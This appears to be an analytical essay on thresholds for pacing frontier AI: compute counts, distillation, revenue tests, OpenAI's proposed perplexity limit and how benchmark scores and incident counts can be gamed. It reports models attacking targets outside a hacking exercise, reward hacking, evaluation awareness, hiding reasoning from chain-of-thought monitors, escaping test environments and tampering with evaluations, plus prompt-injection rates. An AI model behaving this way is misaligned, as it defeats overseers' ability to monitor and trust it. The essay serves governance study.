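Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, transfers capability without adding the first model's training compute to the second model's count. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then spends 8 × 10²⁴ on having it generate private training data and training a smaller model on the results. The parent is over the EU threshold, but the smaller model's count of 8 × 10²⁴ is below it. An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act closed this gap by treating any model distilled from a frontier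 model as a frontier model itself, but the amended Act has no such clause.

Distillation may have a large effect. The think tank IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, distillation has helped the Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute would. IFP had little evidence to calibrate this on, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning.

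All four laws' definitions also exclude compute used while a model is in use. Adding it to the count would hardly help. Llama 3 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a million tokens of reasoning on one problem would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a fifty-millionth of its training compute. Even if a user applied a thousand times as much compute to a dangerous problem, the total would barely change.

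Finally, developers can divide the work. The European Commission blocks the simplest version of this by treating everything a company does to a model after the main run begins, including work that others do on its behalf, as development of the same model. An independent company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated one adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The finished model took 1.19 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but neither company has crossed a threshold. The Commission could still designate the model if it found out about it.

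The American texts have the opposite problem because they add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might therefore arguably have trained a frontier model. One draft amendment from the Illinois General Assembly covered unaffiliated companies that modify a model, but the engrossed bill's definitions leave out that wording.

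### Effective compute

One response to better algorithms is to adjust the count for them. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute that would have been needed to train a model with the methods of some reference date. If $C$ is the raw count and efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years

$$E = C \cdot g^{t}$$

Anthropic built its early safety policies around this adjusted estimate. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. Anthropic planned to infer the increase from results such as a model's loss on a test set. (A limit on perplexity would use that kind of result without converting it into operations.) The 2024 version kept the factor of four, but applied it to domains relevant to the risks and added a separate trigger for six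 months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

The difficulty is choosing $g$. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3x a year. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for a figure as high as 60x. These researchers have also published estimates of 6x and 16x. The table shows what each rate implies for a developer whose raw compute stays the same.

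| Yearly gain, $g$ | Effective compute after two years | Time to a fourfold increase | Raw compute equivalent to 10²⁶ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 15 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6x | 36x | 9 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16x | 256x | 6 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60x | 3,600x | 4 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Within two years at the highest rate, a limit of 10²⁶ effective operations would restrict models that the EU considers too small to presume general-purpose.

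These rates don't all describe the same thing. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining methods between 2012 and 2023. Scher's 60x is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders, including by distillation, so this rate probably overstates the gains available to the leaders. A rule meant to pace the leading developer needs an estimate for the frontier. The catch-up rate is relevant if the concern is how soon many others could build what only one company can build now.

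Choosing a single study wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. Ho and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which implies a gain of 3.3x to 28x over two years. Anthropic could tolerate errors this large because its trigger led to more tests, so setting it off too early took only some staff time. If the same number determined whether a company could train a model at all, the choice of $g$ would probably lead to lawsuits.

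Leaving the count unadjusted is also a problem, because it assumes that $g$ is 1, which none of these studies supports. The AI Act takes a middle course by letting the Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

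Such a review would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so improvements in those models are a reason to raise it.

### Revenue

Revenue seems an even simpler threshold than compute, because companies already keep accounts and often have them audited. New York tests whether a developer and its affiliates had "annual gross revenues" of over $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Neither the New York Act nor the engrossed Illinois bill defines gross revenues.

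That omission could matter to a company near the revenue threshold. Suppose customers pay $700 million for a developer's models through a cloud provider, which keeps 30 percent. The developer's revenue is $700 million if it counts as the seller, but may be only the $490 million it receives if the cloud provider does. Under accounting rules, which company counts as the seller depends on details of their contract, which they can rewrite.

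If a customer pays $120 million in July for a year of access, only half of that counts as revenue in the same calendar year under ordinary accounting rules. The test is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 would not be "large" at any point in 2027, even if it earned $3 billion that year. The test does not use the annualised figures that AI companies often announce, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve.

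New York first tried another financial measure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the original Act covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The New York State Senate text valued that compute at average published cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". On the figures above, GPT-4's training run took about 57 million chip-hours. That would have cost $86 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, below the threshold, or $114 million at $2, above it. The final version dropped the cost test.

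Developers have less reason to understate revenue than most other numbers, because investors and lenders want it to be high. However, developers can change which companies count as their affiliates. The New York and Illinois texts define affiliation by control, so a laboratory that depends on a large company for money and chips, but isn't controlled by it, is judged on its own revenue.

Revenue thresholds in these laws are meant to spare small companies the cost of the heavier duties, not to measure danger. But a developer that keeps its best model for internal use may have a dangerous system and no sales, and a developer that delays a release for safety reasons also delays the revenue that would bring it under those duties. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges part of this problem in its findings, which warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day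 pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

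## Perplexity as a shared limit on AI development

Unlike training compute, log-perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is below the compute thresholds in the American state laws, but a limit on perplexity could still cover these models.

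### How to calculate log-perplexity

For a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the formula for log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token based on the ones before it. Suppose a model gave three tokens of computer code probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the usual choice, the negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, and their average is 0.80 nats. The third token contributes two-thirds of the total, so the score depends heavily on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

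Perplexity is $e^L$, or 2.23 in this example. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.23 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. OpenAI's post bases its argument on this equivalence. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of text, and he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage. Later techniques, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, draw out abilities the model already has.

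### What Pachocki proposed

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out text from the company's internal codebase. The table gives his figures and the perplexities calculated from them, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
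| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

The mathematics results explain much of Pachocki's urgency. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began arriving one after another once it switched to the model at 0.76. He thinks AI systems could make a similar run of discoveries in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's curve already falls steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

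He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Because lower scores are better, a limit of 0.75 would rule out models that score below 0.75. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, adds that companies would agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

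The proposal defines the milestone less clearly than the metric. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Even if perplexity determined when a developer had to stop, somebody would have to judge when the developer could continue.

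### Whether the number stays informative

Pachocki's main argument for perplexity is that it stays useful longer than benchmarks. Most modern benchmarks are too hard to give meaningful scores for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and models had largely saturated the benchmarks of that period by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity has no such ceiling, so analysts can track it across many generations of models. Kaplan agrees that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can also measure it early, before they have taught the model to use tools or work on long tasks.

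For a long stretch, OpenAI's perplexity scores revealed little about its progress. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other training done after the base model was built. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the score had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the progress of those three years, then stopped the company abruptly.

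Part of that flat stretch could come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then o200k for GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, the model has to predict more text at each step, which raises the loss per token. Kaplan's figures put GPT-4o at about 0.904, hardly better than GPT-4's 0.91. But if o200k splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would score 0.859 on the old scale, an improvement over GPT-4 of 0.05 rather than 0.006. The tokenizer change can't explain why GPT-4o and later models that share its tokenizer score so similarly.

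thezvi also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes OpenAI's admission that its held-out set is small. A small set need not create a false trend, since every model reads the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their scores. A more serious possibility is that newer models trained on later company code that reuses parts of the held-out files. Their scores would then improve faster than their general ability.

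### Comparing scores between companies

The first of four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges is that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. They also use different tokenizers, and arithmetic can largely correct for that. *Bits per byte* divides the loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L/\ln 2}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

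Dividing a model's loss per token, in nats, by its average bytes per token and by $\ln 2$ gives its loss in bits per byte. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while model B has a loss of 0.95 and averages 5 bytes. A's loss is then 0.289 bits per byte and B's is 0.274, so B predicts the text better although its loss per token is higher. On a file of a million bytes, A makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 200,000 nats, and B makes 200,000 predictions with a total loss of 190,000 nats. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.90 nats per token would stop A, the weaker model, and allow B.

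In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose another way to adjust perplexity for differences between tokenizers. On their measure, Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters per token, which is some evidence that prediction scores provide information that model size does not.

Microsoft has already made one comparison without conversion. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that the company's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because OpenAI let it use the set and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman calls that access a special case and suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte and find different test sets in future. The two companies are unusually close, since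 Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, is OpenAI's main cloud partner and owns shares in OpenAI, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

Exame also reports that Microsoft pretrained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover this model, but a perplexity limit of 0.82 would.

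Microsoft's result is also relevant to Ord's worry. If Microsoft didn't train on OpenAI's code, a model can reach 0.819 on this test without training on related files. The result doesn't show whether training on such files affected OpenAI's newer, lower scores.

A rule that requires a common tokenizer and a common text must still specify which text to use. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, point out that researchers usually report perplexity on one undivided body of text, although any such body mixes many kinds of language. They built a benchmark to avoid assuming that a score on one kind carries over to others. A model could be excellent at predicting OpenAI's code but mediocre at predicting virology papers, and a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know its score on the papers as well. Requiring several texts would help, but the regulator would then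 have to decide how to weight them.

### What a lower score means for ability

The second weakness Pachocki identifies is that perplexity doesn't directly correspond to any task people care about. For example, nobody needs a model to guess the next token of a company's source code. He expects lower perplexity to bring new abilities, but concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes the same point more bluntly in a comment that thezvi quotes.

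Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity. OpenAI was improving many parts of its models at the same time, so abilities would have risen as perplexity fell even if something else had caused the rise. The 0.76 figure describes only one model. To separate the causes, OpenAI could apply the same later training to several base models with different perplexity scores and compare their results in mathematics.

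A lower score doesn't even guarantee that a model is right more often. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers have made this point, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) works through the mathematics. That paper dates from January, so it isn't a reply to Pachocki. It shows that perplexity rewards a model for greater confidence only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose each token has only two possible values. Model A picks the right one 80 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Model B is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its choice 0.98. Their losses are

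$$L_A = -0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

$$L_B = -0.85\ln 0.98 - 0.15\ln 0.02 \approx 0.60$$

Model B is more accurate but has a worse loss because it assigns very high probability to its wrong answers. This is probably a minor problem for ordinary base models, because pretraining penalises overconfidence. It matters more under a perplexity limit, since a developer could create overconfidence on purpose.

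### Progress outside pretraining

The third weakness is that perplexity does not reflect the gains from later training. Besides comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, Kaplan gives other figures, reported by IT之家, that show how large those gains can be. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

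These comparisons are strong evidence that a limit on perplexity alone would not limit capability, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes "other measurements". He also has a reason to single out pretraining. A reasoning model that works through a problem in text leaves a record that monitors can read, but a stronger base model can do more of the reasoning without writing it down. If the aim is to ensure that current monitors can still oversee models, a limit on base models could be useful even while other progress continues.

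### The unknown floor

The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The loss above that minimum is the *reducible* loss, and the significance of a step depends on how much of the reducible loss it removes.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed from 0.90 to 0.80 | Reducible loss removed from 0.80 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
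| 0.65 | 40% | 67% |

If the floor is at 0.30, two successive limits 0.10 apart would allow fairly similar steps. If the floor is at 0.65, the second step would use up two-thirds of the improvement still possible in pretraining. If the floor is above 0.70, no model will ever reach a limit of 0.70, however capable it becomes.

Rule-writers could place successive limits closer together, but they would need some idea of the floor to choose the spacing. Researchers can estimate the floor by training models of increasing size and extrapolating their loss curve. The limit would then depend partly on an estimated quantity, although developers could still directly measure how close their models are to the limit.

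### How a developer could report a worse score

A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to make their models' scores look worse, the reverse of today's incentive, so auditors would have to look for models that are better at predicting text than they seem.

If developers may choose their own test text, they can pick material that their models predict badly. Requiring the same text for everyone prevents this, but a developer can still control how closely its training data resembles the test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) finds that models score higher on a benchmark when the words in their training data match the benchmark's words more closely. Perplexity probably depends on this overlap at least as much, because it measures how well a model predicts the words themselves. A developer could leave code that resembles the test out of pretraining, report the resulting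 score, and add the code during later training.

The developer could also report the loss of an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Loss falls throughout training and often drops faster near the end, when engineers reduce the size of each adjustment to the model. If the limit were 0.80, a developer could report a checkpoint at 0.81 from before that drop and build its product on the final version at 0.79.

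Developers would have similar freedom in deciding when pretraining ends. Pachocki acknowledges that new algorithms can blur the phases of training, but he thinks developers can still separate creating a model from drawing out its abilities. A developer could declare pretraining finished at a score of 0.81 and call the next trillion tokens "mid-training", even if the model is still learning to predict text. It could also delay the test until after reinforcement learning, which can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A rule could close these gaps by counting the lowest score that any version of the model achieves. Inspectors would then need access to the saved versions and the training logs.

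A cruder method is to change the model's confidence. If the developer of model A in the earlier example rescaled its output so that it gave every choice a probability of 0.98, the loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, but the model would still make the same choices. An auditor could undo this by rescaling the probabilities until the loss is as low as possible. Missing training data is harder to detect, but an auditor could train a copy of the model briefly on similar text. If the loss fell unusually fast, that would suggest the model was more capable than its reported loss indicated.

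In the earlier model with two channels of progress, the measured limit had an advantage because nobody could distort the measurement. But a developer that controls its own test, training data and checkpoints can distort its measured perplexity. How much it must give up to do this depends on how much an inspector is allowed to see.

### Replies to the proposal

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that two people at METR welcomed OpenAI's figures. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits, and urged other companies to publish theirs. A colleague posting as Tenobrus, in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing AI development but considered it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' scores can't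 be compared at first, since the most useful information is how fast each company's own models are improving.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained the company's perplexity scores. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative. He also guessed that securities law might keep the company silent until 14 December, because it had recently sold shares to the public.

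Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve ten days before that date. He warned that readers can compare the shape of the two companies' curves but not their height, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders can therefore see whether both are speeding up, but not which is ahead.

Kaplan's article is also Anthropic's statement of what it would prefer. He doesn't reject perplexity outright, but says it has drawbacks that "a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate". According to IT之家's summary, his plan would combine capability benchmarks that developers run after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, which would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model to build its successor. AI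 Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly recommends a capability index, ideally with private benchmarks to make it harder for companies to game.

Since Pachocki also wants other measurements, the two proposals overlap. The sharper disagreement is over what developers would do if a rule restricted pretraining. Kaplan expects them to rely more on reinforcement learning, and he warns that badly designed training tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. According to IT之家, his evidence is that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. On that evidence, a cap on pretraining could lead to models that are similarly capable but worse behaved.

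Four models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and they may differ in more than size. Kaplan cautions that evaluation awareness complicates the trend, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. He also accepts part of Pachocki's case. Stronger base models can reason more without showing it in their chain of thought, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when asked. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they make separate monitoring models more capable as the monitored models grow.

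## Test scores and incident counts

Kaplan's plan for pacing AI relies partly on capability benchmarks, which count completed tasks. Companies can change a benchmark score, or a count of incidents such as AI agents entering systems without permission, through their choices about testing and monitoring, even though both numbers look simple. A model that recognises a test can also change its own score.

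### Choosing the tasks

The same model can do well or badly depending on which tasks the testers pick. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, succeeded 42.4 percent of the time, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also used some of the hardest ExploitGym problems in a separate safety test, where Astra's success rate was 1.3 percent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra would exceed a limit of 10 percent on the full set but stay far below it on the hard problems.

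Testers also need tasks that the model hasn't seen. *Contamination* occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability that OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects, so its answers are online. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID number. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, so testers can't subtract those points from the scores.

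Newer tasks reduce the problem for a while, which is one reason to rotate secret test sets. After Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a related hacking test, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months.

Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, raises scores, so it helps developers who want their models to look capable. Under a capability limit, higher scores would hurt developers, giving them a good reason to remove test material from their training data. This is a rare case in which a limit could make a measurement more accurate.

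### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. Its effect on a score can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, both published on the same day. The results also depend on how much reasoning the testers let the model do.

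| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again.

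Either harness is a reasonable choice, because the Standard one treats every company's models alike and the Provider Adapter is closer to the products people use. OpenAI has an interest in the Provider Adapter, which raises its scores, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and confirmed that the effect is large. Under a capability limit, OpenAI would instead benefit from lower scores. A limit of 80 percent would allow Astra if it were tested with the Standard harness and stop it if it were tested with the Provider Adapter. The higher score is the relevant one for a rule about what a model could do for skilled users.

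Mixing harnesses also makes progress look faster. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like many other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

Incident counts also depend on how the instructions are worded. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both counts are correct, but the rates differ by a factor of 30.

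### Attempts and passes

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software. Its score on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70 percent, if every task was equally hard, to 99.2 percent, if Astra always solved most tasks and never solved the rest.

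Allowing more attempts raises a model's scores on capability tests, but it also raises attackers' success rate in security tests. The security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read while working. OpenAI's system card gives the attackers' success rate as 8.5 percent over 15 tries per scenario. By the same formula, the single-try rate could have been as low as 0.6 percent. A rule about attackers who can keep trying should use the rate over many tries, and a rule about an action a model can attempt only once should use the single-try rate.

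Someone must also decide what counts as a pass. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests of the model's code. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. Some tests required details that the task description didn't specify, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't mention.

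That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If no model could fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it had memorized some of the answers. Strict tests were therefore lowering scores while contamination was raising them. The audit was better at finding strict tests than lenient ones, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

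OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so without cheating, since some of the tests are lenient enough to pass incomplete work, but no one can tell from the score how often that happened.

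Scoring rules can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, which gives GPT-5.5 56.5 and Sol 57.0. The adjustment is reasonable, but a rule that stopped models scoring above 56.8 would stop GPT-5.5 if it used the original scores and Sol if it used the adjusted ones.

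Developers also revise test scores. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Better checks had found three more answers that the model reached in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked all three wrong. For a version with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 such answers, removed the leaked material and ran those problems again. Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score fell by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

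Reward hacking, which also complicates the scoring of time horizons, is much more common in some models than in others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites a Gray Swan comparison in which the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a benchmark's checks miss reward hacking, its scores will be inflated much more for some companies' models than for others.

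### Publishing one result out of many

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks them to vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering two million of these comparisons and 243 models. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, it identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested before launching Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company that tests many variants can release the one with the best score and leave the other results unpublished. Arena scores are strictly estimates, but selective publication would distort a plain pass rate in the same way.

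To measure the advantage of testing several variants, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper's results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

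LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, and that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and is open to any company. It estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the simulation's result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that new votes after release soon remove any advantage gained by luck.

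The arithmetic supports LMArena's claim about luck. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of 20 averages about $1.9s$ above the mean, and the best of 50 about $2.2s$. LMArena's 11 points imply that $s$ is about 5, which is plausible when identical models each get thousands of votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires an $s$ of about 27, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

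But those differences may be specific to the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Willison thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the main issue, that companies can choose the best of many results.

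Under a capability limit, a developer would want to publish the worst result. The margins of error for the two identical copies imply an $s$ of about 11. A developer that tested 27 identical copies and reported the lowest score would then understate the model's ability by about 22 points. New votes after release would correct the score, but too late if the limit was meant to decide whether to allow the release. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted result. That would also work for a limit, provided the developer couldn't run the same test in private first.

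### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can change a score without any decision by the company. OpenAI published rates of evaluation awareness for recent models in its system card and in a November study, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. Anthropic published rates in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

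| Model | Rate of awareness | How testers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort | Apollo Research counted runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, across six test environments |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | OpenAI looked for similar statements in simulated coding work for its own staff |
| Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% in a safety test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use | OpenAI compared written reasoning in the test with similar cases from real coding work |
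| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Anthropic used readings of the model's internal state and counted cases in which awareness shaped a choice |

These rates aren't comparable with each other. Reading a model's written reasoning misses any awareness the model doesn't write down, and Anthropic says of an earlier model, Mythos 5, that such awareness is "not always verbalized". Reading internal states can catch more, but a second model has to judge what the readings mean. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions for that model.

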